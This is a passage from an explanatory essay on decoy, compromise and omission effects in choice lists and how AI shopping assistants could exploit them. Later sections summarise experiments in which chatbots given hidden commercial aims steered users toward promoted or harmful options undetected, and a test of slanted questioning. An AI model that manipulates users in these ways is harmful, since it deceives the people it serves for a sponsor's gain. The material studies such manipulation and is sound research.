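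They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the set, customers bought it slightly more often relative to its rival. The estimated shift was about 2 percentage points when the cheaper wine had this advantage and about 1 point when the more expensive one did. The association was much weaker among people who bought wine often.

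Data like these can show how people spend their own money, and the sample is large enough to measure even a 1-point difference. They are less good at showing what caused the difference. Shops choose wines to suit their local customers, and the researchers used those same customers' purchases to decide which wines to place in the set. Local tastes could therefore link the set to the choice without any decoy effect. Devine and colleagues controlled for the number of wines, their prices and ratings, and weekends, but only random variation in what shops stock, like the random assignment on the flight website, would remove the problem.

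Another problem with comparing each wine with an average is that a wine can dominate the average without dominating any actual bottle. For example, a £7 wine with 3.8 stars dominates the average of a £12 wine with 4.2 stars and a £5 wine with 3.2 stars, which is £8.50 and 3.7 stars, but it dominates neither wine individually. A further analysis partly addresses this by showing that preference for a wine grew with the share of individual wines it dominated. But the method still misses the purest decoys, because a wine that nobody buys never appears in the records.

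The main analysis also counted only purchases of the two wines in each pair, so it measures their relative share. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1 or 2% toward more expensive wines could have brought in roughly £19,000 over the three months, but that estimate would be too high if the dominated wines took some of those sales.

The wine and flight results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because an effect of one or two points would be detectable in data on millions of purchases but could easily go undetected on the flight website.

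A related pattern appears in search results, where there are no prices. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from 841 search sessions and compared pages with a similar but less relevant page nearby to pages without one. Users were more likely to click on a page with such a decoy and rated it more useful. This evidence is also observational and has the same weakness as the wine study. The two studies agree on who is most affected, since users who knew less about the topic gave pages with decoys higher usefulness ratings.

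### When a recommendation claims to be personal

In *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023) tested whether personalisation changes how decoys work. Participants rated films and then saw a list of recommendations that was either personalised or not. Adding a decoy increased demand for the target film in the non-personalised list but reduced it in the personalised one.

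*Personalization and the Decoy Effect* (2021), an earlier conference paper from the same team, also reported that the decoy hurt the personalised list, but for the non-personalised list it reported only that the decoy did no harm. The backfire in personalised lists is therefore the more consistent of the two findings.

Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to trust. People expect a personalised recommender to be reliable, and an obviously worse film suggests that it isn't. Bogard and colleagues' research on sellers independently tests part of this explanation. In their binoculars experiment, people who saw the decoy also expected the seller's products to be lower quality than other sellers'. Differences in distrust accounted statistically for about 79% of the decoy's effect on the decision to look elsewhere. However, the researchers measured distrust and that decision in the same survey,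 so this figure alone can't show that one caused the other.

Their later experiments are more convincing. In one, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *A Common Marketing Nudge Can Foster Consumer Distrust*, people rated their distrust of an internet provider from 1 to 11. The average was 4.46 when the provider offered two plans and 6.22 when it added a third that was slower and more expensive than another. When the third plan was a sensible option instead, the average was 4.17, so the longer list didn't cause the distrust. In another experiment, 37.3% of people chose the investment firm whose menu included a decoy over one whose menu didn't. That rose to 47% when people learned that both firms had a trust rating of 4.8 out of 5. The ratings removed most of the decoy firm's disadvantage, as we would expect if distrust was the cause.

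These results support the claim that a bad option lowers trust in whoever offers it, but they don't fully explain the film result. When people had to choose from the binoculars seller's options, the decoy still helped the target, whereas the decoy film hurt the target film. Perhaps people who distrusted the recommender rejected its whole list, or the bad film made the similar target look bad by association. Under the first explanation, all the recommended films should lose about equally, while under the second, the target should lose most.

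The flight website showed neither an attraction effect nor a backfire. Users selected flights about as often whether or not the panel recommended a dominated one. Because the recommendations weren't personalised, the trust explanation doesn't predict a backfire, but it also doesn't explain why there was no attraction effect.

### Comparison tables and personal advice

None of these experiments used an AI assistant, so applying their results to one is an inference. An assistant that puts laptops A, B and D in a table of prices and battery hours comes close to the conditions of the 1982 experiments. Every attribute is a number, and the layout makes it easy to compare one attribute at a time. Decoys, if they work in an assistant's replies at all, are most likely to work in a table like this. An assistant that asks about the user's travel habits and then recommends the same three laptops "for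 you" is more like the personalised film service. The user may wonder why it suggested D, and then doubt what it says about B.

Shopping assistants often do both in one reply. A table makes the two effects hard to separate because D helps B only if the user notices that B dominates D, and noticing this also raises suspicion. When Bogard and colleagues excluded participants who had missed the dominance in the binoculars experiment, the rise in people looking elsewhere grew from about 9 points to 15. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing the same laptops in a table or in prose, and describing them as either popular choices or personal picks.

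Product knowledge probably matters too. The wine and search studies both suggest that less experienced people are more susceptible, and people may be especially likely to ask an assistant about things they don't know well.

The assistant and the seller may also have different interests. An assistant that searches existing products can't invent laptop D, but B's manufacturer can start selling D and let the assistant find it. If the user then loses trust, they may blame the assistant for recommending D, while the manufacturer keeps any extra sales of B.

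## Why do people favour the middle option?

Suppose the assistant replaces the decoy with laptop C, which costs 1,300 euros and runs for 20 hours. Laptop A still costs 600 euros and runs for 8 hours, and B costs 900 euros and runs for 14, so B is now in the middle on both price and battery life. If this position raises B's share relative to A's, researchers call the rise a *compromise effect*.

Unlike a decoy, C has the longest battery life on the list, so no other option dominates it. Moving from B to C costs 400 euros for 6 more hours, or about 67 euros an hour, so anyone who values an hour at more than that should buy C. The user from the earlier examples values an hour at 50 euros and shouldn't buy it, since C is worth −300 euros to them, while A and B are each worth −200.

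Everyone who wants C would have bought B if C weren't there. Suppose 50 of 100 users buy A and 50 buy B, and 20 of B's buyers value an hour at more than 67 euros. Adding C should then split the users 50, 30 and 20, and B's share among those who buy A or B should fall from 50% to 37.5%. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, call this expectation the betweenness inequality. Under plausible conditions, a new option at one end should hurt the middle option more than it hurts the option at the other end, but in their experiments it often hurt the middle option less.

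### Cameras, batteries and calculators

Simonson and Tversky showed 106 students pictures and descriptions of two Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. Half chose the $169.99 camera and half chose the $239.99 one. Another 115 students saw the same two cameras and a third at $469.99. In that group, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

The middle camera's relative share therefore rose from 50% to 72%. Its absolute share rose by only 7 points, about one standard error for groups of this size. Adding the third camera clearly shifted choices between the other two, but it may not have increased sales of the middle one. The studies pooled in *Where are the context effects?* show the same pattern for the compromise effect.

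Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that people would favour the middle option and tested this on 372 students. Across five kinds of product, an option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

His cleanest test used calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. Students also saw a third battery that they could not choose. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the third battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% chose the 12-hour one. Since nobody could choose the third battery, it could not have taken buyers from either of the others.

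In another test, each student saw three neighbouring calculators from a row of five. Calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair.

| Calculator | Share when the list ran from 8 to 24 functions | From 16 to 32 | From 24 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions | 5% | – | – |
| 16 functions | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions | – | 29% | 40% |
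| 40 functions | – | – | 24% |

The 16-function calculator was as popular as the 24-function one when it was in the middle, but clearly less popular when it was at the end. However, the 24-function calculator did no better in the middle (45%) than at the top of the first list (47%), which again shows that the result depends heavily on the measure.

### Avoiding the ends, or only one end

*Extremeness aversion* is the tendency to avoid options at the ends of the range shown. Simonson and Tversky derive it from loss aversion. They assume that people compare each option with the others and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. A has a large price advantage over C but a large battery disadvantage, while B has only small disadvantages compared with either.

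If people avoid both ends, the middle option, B, gains on A when C joins the list, and also gains on C when A joins. If they avoid only one end, B gains on only that rival, which Simonson and Tversky call *polarization*. In their example, 51% of people chose an Emerson cassette player at $39.99 when the only alternative was a Sony at $149.99. When the list also included a Sony at $64.99, the Emerson's share fell to 9%, while the expensive Sony still got 43%.

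In several comparisons of this kind, people avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price. Simonson and Tversky suggest that quality seems more important because it is the purpose of a purchase, while price is only the means. They admit that this is a guess, but it fits a test with CD players, where the pattern favoured sound quality, which people in a separate study had judged more important.

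If people choose laptops the way they chose cassette players, a composer who wants to sell C could add B. Many people who might have bought A would then choose B, leaving A with few buyers. C would lose far fewer buyers than A.

### The relative-advantage model

Tversky and Simonson's relative-advantage model turns this explanation into arithmetic. Each option starts with its ordinary value v, then gains credit for how it compares with every other option in the set S:

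V(x in S) = v(x) + θ × sum of R(x, y) over all other y in S

R(x, y) = advantages of x over y / (advantages of x over y + weighted disadvantages of x against y)

R always lies between 0 and 1, and θ sets how much the comparisons matter. A disadvantage counts for more than an equal advantage, and doubling a disadvantage more than doubles its weight. For this example, let a disadvantage of t euros count as t + t²/300, so that one of 300 euros counts as 600 and one of 600 euros counts as 1,800.

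With only A and B on the list, each has an advantage worth 300 euros and a disadvantage worth 300 euros, so both score 300/(300 + 600) = 0.333 and the user is still indifferent. When C is added, A saves 700 euros against C but gives up 12 hours worth 600 euros, so it scores 700/(700 + 1,800) = 0.280. B saves 400 euros against C and gives up only 6 hours worth 300 euros, so it scores 400/(400 + 600) = 0.400.

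| Laptop | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.613 |
| B | 0.333 | – | 0.400 | 0.733 |
| C | 0.205 | 0.243 | – | 0.448 |

If θ is 500 euros, A comes to −200 + 307 = 107, B to −200 + 367 = 167 and C to −300 + 224 = −76. B now leads A by 60 euros, although the user's views on price and battery life have not changed.

Part of that lead comes from C's price rather than B's position. An extra hour of battery life costs 50 euros between A and B but 67 between B and C, so C makes B's battery look cheap. Simonson and Tversky call this *trade-off contrast*. If C cost 1,200 euros, an extra hour would also cost 50 euros between B and C, and B's lead would shrink to 42 euros. The camera experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because the third camera cost $230 more than the second and may have made the second look like good value.

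Ordinary loss aversion alone would not produce the remaining 42 euros. If every disadvantage counted double, each comparison on the list with the 1,200-euro laptop would score one third, and B would gain nothing from being in the middle. The 42 euros arise only if the weight of a disadvantage grows faster than its size.

Simonson and Tversky (1992) sketch another explanation, in which people compare each option with the worst price and battery life on the list, and each further improvement counts for less. If each improvement scores the square root of its value in euros, A gets 26.5 points for costing 700 euros less than C. B gets 20.0 for costing 400 euros less than C and 17.3 for 6 extra hours of battery life, worth 300 euros, for a total of 37.3. C gets 24.5 for its battery. With only A and B on the list, each scores 17.3.

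Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan report in *Extending Compromise Models* that models with a single reference point, like this one, did better than models, such as the relative-advantage model, that use every option as a reference point for every other. But *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) cites eye-tracking evidence that people typically compare two options at a time on one attribute. The relative-advantage model may therefore be closer to how people look at a list, even if a simpler formula better predicts what they pick.

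### What the range might tell a buyer

Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, argues that rational consumers can show the compromise effect. A buyer may not know how many hours of battery life they need, but think they are a fairly typical user. If the laptops on a list run for 8 and 14 hours, 14 looks generous, but adding a 20-hour laptop makes 14 look normal. Inferring their needs from the list is reasonable as long as shops stock what people need.

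Firms can respond by selling what Kamenica calls premium loss leaders, expensive products that exist mainly to increase demand for something else. Simonson and Tversky describe a case that looks like this, although they doubt that the shop planned it. Williams-Sonoma sold a bread maker for $275, then added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the new one, but sales of the cheaper one almost doubled. There was no comparison group, so something else may have raised sales. The cheaper bread maker was also in the middle only if we count buying nothing as an option.

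*The Role of Inference in Context Effects* measured how much of the effect such reasoning could explain. Participants in an experiment said where they thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality, and the paper calculated how far those beliefs alone would shift their choices. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average effect for the products in the study.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment with people who had first looked at the same five cameras, and the middle camera still gained. Simonson's students knew the range on the market, which for calculators was 6 to 98 functions. All three lists came from the lower half of that range, so the students had little reason to treat the middle of their list as typical of the market. But they could still have wondered why someone had picked those particular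 options, and neither study rules out such inferences.

The two accounts differ on whether choosing the middle option is a mistake. A user who values an hour of battery life at 45 euros would value A at −240 euros and B at −270. If adding C leads them to buy B through extremeness aversion alone, they end up 30 euros worse off. But if they were unsure what an hour was worth and learned from C's presence something about what people like them need, B may be the better choice.

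The two explanations also make different predictions when whoever chose the options has an interest in the result. If users learn that the assistant's developer earns a commission on B, those who treat the range as information should trust it less, so the compromise effect should shrink. Extremeness aversion gives no reason for it to shrink, because B's disadvantages are as small as before. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same three laptops and varying only what they are told about who chose the laptops.

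However, a user may not become suspicious without being told. In Bogard and colleagues' internet-provider experiment, a sensible third plan attracted less suspicion than a decoy. Laptop C may do the same, because it is a sensible product for some buyers.

### When the effect is stronger or weaker

Simonson had a third explanation, that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they have the best reasons for. He asked 21 graduate students to think aloud while choosing. They used more words than the median for 71% of the choices that ended in the middle option, compared with 32% of the others. Most students who chose the middle option gave its position as their reason, for example by calling it a compromise. Choosing the middle option therefore looks more like deliberation than a quick shortcut.

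If so, rushing people should weaken the effect. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, review research in which the effect is stronger when people are under little time pressure, cannot decline to choose, lack information or choose for somebody else. Showing the options graphically rather than numerically also strengthens it, whereas decoys mostly stop working when pictures replace numbers. Familiarity should weaken the effect, and Simonson and Tversky expect little effect on someone who always buys the same brand.

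Evidence is mixed on whether people favour the middle option more when they have to justify their choice. In Simonson's pilot study, the effect was stronger among students who expected their class to evaluate their choices. In the main study, the difference was 2.6 points and not significant overall, but it was significant at Simonson's own university, where students took the warning about evaluation more seriously. Another 100 students thought that a middle choice was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, and some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy".

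Someone using an assistant can close the window or ask for other options, which should weaken the preference for the middle option. But users often know little about the product, which should strengthen it.

### Plans, subscriptions and policies

The effect can occur with any options that people can put in order. The economist David Laibson gives the example of a free nature hike, where more people might choose 4 miles from a list of 1, 4 and 7 than from a list of 1 and 4. An assistant that offers a cautious, a balanced and a bold savings plan creates the same kind of list. The word "balanced" is also a recommendation, so a test of how the plan's position affects choices would have to remove the labels.

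Subscription tiers are another example. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla asked about 300 people to imagine that ChatGPT was offering new plans. When the only options were a limited free plan and a $20 subscription, 66% chose the free plan. When the options also included a plan that offered the latest model free but with advertisements, 70% chose that plan, 18% the limited free plan and 12% the subscription.

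They interpret this as a compromise effect, but the new plan may just have been a good deal, since it offered the AI's full capabilities for free. The experiment also added the middle option rather than an extreme one. A cleaner test would compare the free plan with the advertising plan, then add the $20 subscription and see whether the advertising plan gains on the free one. OpenAI's actual prices are closer to that design, because its $200 Pro plan puts the $20 Plus plan in the middle.

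With policies, the composer can often choose where the list starts and stops. Suppose a city is considering a daily congestion charge, and 100 residents ask an assistant for three options. Their preferred charges are 0, 5, 10 and 15 euros, with 25 residents preferring each. The first column of results assumes that everyone picks the option closest to their preferred charge. The second assumes that 40% of those who would have picked the lowest or highest option pick the middle one instead.

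| Charges on the list | Residents pick the nearest charge | Some move to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 10 euros | 25, 25 and 50 | 15, 55 and 30 |
| 5, 10 and 15 euros | 50, 25 and 25 | 30, 55 and 15 |

If residents favour the middle, changing one end of the list turns a 55% majority for 5 euros into a 55% majority for 10. Only a quarter of the residents prefer either charge, and every option on both lists is a real proposal with some support. The assistant could describe every option fairly and still determine the winner by choosing which ones to list.

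A composer who misjudges how residents choose would get the wrong result. To help the 10-euro charge, the composer should show 5, 10 and 15 euros to people who favour the middle option, but 0, 5 and 10 to people who pick the charge nearest to the one they want, because supporters of 15 euros would then pick 10. The experiments above used consumer products and services, not political positions or options written by an AI model, so they can't show which behaviour is more realistic for a policy. People with firm political views probably pick the nearest charge, and people who have never thought about congestion charges are more likely to favour the middle.

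## What can a list achieve by leaving options out?

Suppose the shops also sell laptop E, which costs 650 euros and runs for 13 hours, but the assistant lists only A and B. E is worth 50 × 13 − 650 = 0 euros to the user from the earlier examples, while A and B are each worth −200. The user can choose freely between A and B, but either choice leaves them 200 euros worse off than E would.

The loss from an omission is

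loss = value of the best available option − value of the best listed option.

For this user, the loss is 0 − (−200) = 200 euros. The formula assumes that people pick the best option they can see, so it gives zero loss for leaving out a laptop that the user wouldn't have bought anyway, such as the decoy D.

The loss depends on the user's tastes, but E would suit almost anyone who cares only about price and battery life. It costs 50 euros more than A and runs for 5 more hours, so it is better than A for anyone who values an hour at more than 10 euros. B costs 250 euros more than E and runs for only one more hour, so it is better than E only for people who value an hour at more than 250 euros. Everyone between those limits would buy E from the full list, but none of them can buy it from the short one, so leaving E out cuts its share among them by 100 points. By comparison, the decoys in the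 1982 experiment raised the target's share by about 9 points.

Leaving out E doesn't determine who gets the sale, because users still have to choose between A and B. A composer who earns a commission on B would also have to remove A or persuade users that B is better. Each removal makes the list worse for users, until they would do better to ignore it.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

People who recognise a decoy on a list may start to distrust the seller, as they did in the binoculars experiment, but users have nothing to recognise when a laptop is left out. Buying B doesn't reveal the omission either, because B runs for 14 hours, as listed, and the user has no reason to complain.

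*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) studies people who search a database whose owner has its own interests. To check whether the results are the best matches, users would need to see what the owner left out, which the owner may not show them. When the researchers searched a well-known shopping website for headphones, the first ten pages of results included nothing from Skullcandy. When they asked for brands other than the major ones and sorted by rating, two Skullcandy products rated 4.8 and 4.9 appeared on the first page.

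That doesn't prove the website was hiding the brand. The default order may reflect sales or delivery times, and Aryal and colleagues use the case only to imagine what a biased source might do. But someone who had never heard of Skullcandy would have had no reason to think it was missing. Retrieving every product isn't practical, because such sites limit how much data they return and few users could sort through it all.

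Aryal and colleagues also give a simple account of when a website will respect a user's wishes. In their example, the website earns a commission c if it ranks an expensive pair of headphones first, but loses L if the user is dissatisfied. It ranks the cheaper pair first for a price-conscious user as long as c is smaller than L. This protects users well against obviously bad results but poorly against omissions, because users who don't know about E won't be dissatisfied that it's missing, so L may be close to zero.

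### The power to make the only proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a list's composer can gain in public spending decisions by controlling what people may choose. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the *agenda setter*, wants the largest possible budget and puts one proposal to a referendum. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets.

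Take a voter who wants spending of 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 20, rejecting the proposal leaves the voter 30 below their ideal, so they will accept anything up to 30 above it. The setter therefore proposes 80. The voter would have preferred 50, or 60, or 70, but nobody has proposed those. If the fallback is some level r below 50, the highest proposal the voter accepts is

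50 + (50 − r) = 100 − r.

| Fallback | Highest proposal the voter accepts | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | none above 60, so spending stays there | 10 |

A worse fallback gives the setter more power, so voters can be better off when an official may spend some money without asking them. An official who can spend 40 without a vote gets at most 60 from this voter, while one who has to ask for everything can get 100. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress, might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. Legislators might approve a very large budget for an important programme if the alternative was no budget at all.

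Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base that depended on each district's finances in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more than similar districts with a high one. If proposals compete freely, the base should make no difference. They were still developing the test when they published the model in 1978, so the paper has no data to support its prediction.

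The model assumes a single vote with full turnout and a setter who knows what every voter wants. If the setter thinks a voter wants 50 but the voter wants 45, the voter will accept at most 70, so a proposal of 80 fails and the setter is left with 20. With many voters, the setter needs support from at least half, and the decisive voter isn't always the one in the middle. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) went on to consider uncertain turnout and how a setter might exploit a series of elections.

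The setter's power also depends on having no competition. If a rival could propose 70, the voter would prefer that to 80, and further proposals would push spending down toward 50. Letting the voter amend the proposal would have the same effect, because the voter could change 80 to 50.

Someone using an assistant has all of these protections to some degree. They can open a second assistant, ask the first for something cheaper, or keep their old laptop. Suppose keeping the old laptop is worth −250 euros to them. If the assistant shows only B, worth −200, they will still buy it. But if they know that an evening of searching would take 40 euros' worth of their time and turn up E, their fallback rises to −40 and they reject B. The composer could then make this user give up at most 40 euros, the value of the time needed to look elsewhere. This limit applies only if the user knows there is a better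 option to find.

### Should users treat silence as bad news?

Suspicious buyers can, in theory, force sellers to reveal what they know. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and the process is called *unravelling*. Suppose sellers of used laptops know the battery's condition on a scale from 1 to 5, each condition is equally common, and sellers can prove it for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average battery, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will disclose the condition of theirs. The remaining silent sellers have batteries from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 now disclose too. The average falls to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 follow. In the end, only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has a 1.

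Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea in a laboratory game where senders with private information chose what to disclose to receivers, who then had to act on it. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. If it had been complete, only senders with the worst information would have stayed silent. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Their stated beliefs showed this as well as their actions, so they had misjudged the silence and not just acted carelessly. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

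The receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, and a laptop buyer gets hardly any. To learn from experience that the assistant's lists are incomplete, the user would have to come across E after buying B, and perhaps make several similar discoveries with other products.

However, organizations sometimes withhold favorable information too. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research by Luca and Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Similarly, a study by Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while others with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A diner who always assumed that an undisclosed rating was bad would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants.

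Unravelling is even harder to apply to an option that isn't on the list. The buyer of a used laptop can see that the advertisement doesn't mention the battery, but an assistant's user doesn't see that E is missing. The incentives also differ, because E's manufacturer wants the user to know about E but doesn't control the list, and a composer who earns more from B has no reason to mention E.

To be suitably sceptical, the user would need to know how widely the assistant searched, since two laptops picked from three hundred mean something different from two picked from three. They would also need a rough idea of the market, because 900 euros for a laptop with 14 hours of battery life looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that 650 euros can buy 13 hours. And they would need to know whether whoever composed the list earns more from some products than from others.

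Even a user who knew all this might find it hard to correct for the composer's habits. In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio describes a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers are persuaded, but others ignore him. Banchio argues that an assistant that doesn't know its user's preferences should therefore vary its questions and recommendations. If he is right, users will find it hardest to learn the habits of the assistants that steer them most effectively.

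A suspicious user also has to decide what to do. There is no point in thinking less of A and B, because their prices and battery lives are still accurate. The sensible response is to look for other laptops, which is worthwhile if

chance of finding a better laptop × gain from finding it > cost of searching.

With a possible gain of 200 euros and a search that costs 40, searching is worthwhile if the user thinks the chance of finding a better option is higher than 20%. Someone who believes the assistant has already searched the whole market will put that chance much lower, so the users who trust the assistant most are the least likely to discover that E exists.

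### Adding a path that people hadn't considered

People also leave options out of their own lists, and an assistant can suggest what they missed. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 young adults in the United States to name an important decision they were unsure about and the two options they were considering. Some then talked with AI avatars of themselves 30 years older, each portraying life after choosing one of the options. The avatars had an artificially aged version of the participant's face and a copy of their voice.

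One group of 40 also met a third avatar, whose path the AI had invented from the participant's goals and values. For example, someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer, who had mentioned a passion for teaching, might meet a future self who was a professor of bioengineering. In this group, 20.0% came to prefer the third path. In the control group of 37, who thought about their decision without avatars, 2.7% came to prefer something other than their original two options.

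That is eight people compared with one. The difference is statistically significant, but with a group of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the control group neither saw a third option nor talked to an avatar about any option. Talking to avatars seems to matter a lot by itself. Among people who met avatars for only their own two options, 34.2% switched from one to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed the avatars to show each path turning out well. A group that only read the third option in a line of text would help separate the effect of the longer list from the effect of talking to an appealing avatar with the participant's own voice.

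Some of the eight presumably needed the suggestion, since people can't choose a career that hasn't occurred to them. But the result doesn't show that they were worse off without it, because nobody knows whether the third path would have been better for them. The experiment measured people's intentions rather than what they later did, and those who changed their minds tended to have weaker intentions afterwards.

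### Leaving out a question

An assistant can also steer a user away from an option by never asking about what makes it attractive. Suppose A and B weigh the same, and the assistant asks whether battery life matters more than weight. A user who says yes will probably get a recommendation for B, even though they would have been indifferent between the two if the assistant had asked about price.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. In each case, two products scored equally on one attribute, and each was stronger on one of two others. A language model asked the shopper one question about which of two attributes mattered more, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate model then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

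When instructions told the first model to ask a neutral question, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. The rate was still 40% when the instructions also mentioned that the platform benefited from that product but told the first model to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when they told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with the neutral question, the slanted question left 12 of the simulated shoppers worse off and none better off.

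Li illustrates the problem with two pairs of headphones that have equally good batteries. One pair is much more comfortable, and the other is much better on an attribute that the assistant doesn't ask about. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about comfort says comfort, and so does a shopper who cares mainly about the missing attribute, as long as comfort matters to them more than battery life. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two shoppers, so the assistant recommends the comfortable pair to both, which is right for the first and wrong for the second.

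An AI judge had the same difficulty. It rated the recommendation as consistent with the conversation in all 20 of the misleading cases it checked, including five in which the shopper did noticeably worse than they could have. But when it assessed the questions separately, it identified all 20 as one-sided. An auditor should therefore check the assistant's questions as well as whether its advice follows from the answers. Adding a second, neutral question removed almost all of the harm, though making the first question neutral worked just as well.

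Li cautions that this proves little. The shoppers' preferences and payoffs were invented, and all the product categories used the same simple template. Only the version with explicit instructions to omit something important caused harm, and the milder commercial instruction changed nothing. The test shows that questions alone can steer a recommendation, even when the model making it has no bias toward the sponsor, but it is not evidence that any real platform does this.

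### When leaving things out is useful

A list of every laptop on the market would help no one. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a controlled agenda in politics similarly saves people the effort of making decisions. Leaving out an option therefore harms the user only if they lose more by missing it than they gain from a shorter list.

Suppose the assistant leaves out 20 laptops, the best of which is worth 5 euros more to the user than anything on the list. If reading about each one takes a euro's worth of attention, the user would use 20 euros' worth of attention to gain 5 euros, so leaving them out helps the user. Adding E to the list would also take a euro's worth of attention, but the user would gain 200 euros. The comparison is harder for a viewpoint left out of a political answer, because the viewpoint's value isn't measured in euros.

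Sometimes the user has asked for the omission. If they set a limit of 620 euros, the assistant has a good reason to leave out E. But if the limit was only a rough guess, they would probably want to know that another 30 euros would buy a laptop that runs 5 hours longer than A. A good salesperson would mention it, or at least ask how firm the limit was.

The loss is the same whether the developer hid E to earn a commission on B or E's manufacturer forgot to submit its product data. One list can't show which happened, but many lists might. If laptops like E go missing about equally often whether or not the developer earns a commission on their rivals, the cause is probably innocent, such as poor data. If they go missing mainly when the developer earns that commission, an accident is hard to believe.

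## Do people follow a tilted assistant, and do they notice?

An assistant that lists laptops A and B can still favour B in what it writes about them. Several research teams have tested how well this works by giving a chatbot a hidden aim, letting people talk to it and recording what they chose afterwards. Many people followed the chatbot's lead without noticing. But these experiments mostly kept the options fixed, so they measure the effect of the chatbot's words rather than its selection of options.

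### Fixed options and a hidden aim

An early test, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, in a hypothetical purchase. Participants first had 10 minutes to discuss the books with a GPT-4 shopping assistant. The researchers had told the assistant to promote *Norwegian Wood* to one group and *Kafka on the Shore* to the other, but not to lie.

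The share of people who chose *Norwegian Wood* was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted that book than when it promoted the rival. If the groups were the same size, about 68% of people chose the book the assistant promoted, compared with the 50% we would expect if its advice had no effect. The assistant mentioned the promoted book about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times. No group had a neutral assistant, so we can't tell whether one book was easier to promote than the other.

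Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, added a neutral assistant and raised the number of options to four. Each of their 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each situation, one option suited the person described, and the other three would harm them. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

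The manipulative assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, had one of the harmful options as its hidden target. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A second version also received a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least 10 turns, and the researchers counted the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

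| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The tactics added almost nothing, so a company could get this effect without expertise in psychology. In the neutral column, more than a quarter of purchase decisions got worse even though the assistant was trying to help. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim, which would shrink the gap from 33 points to about 27. The harmful moves also include switches from one harmful option to another, so not all of them count as successes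 for the hidden target.

### Sponsored books in a real catalogue

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a more realistic test, which used a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books priced between $2.99 and $10. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each picked a book they expected to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

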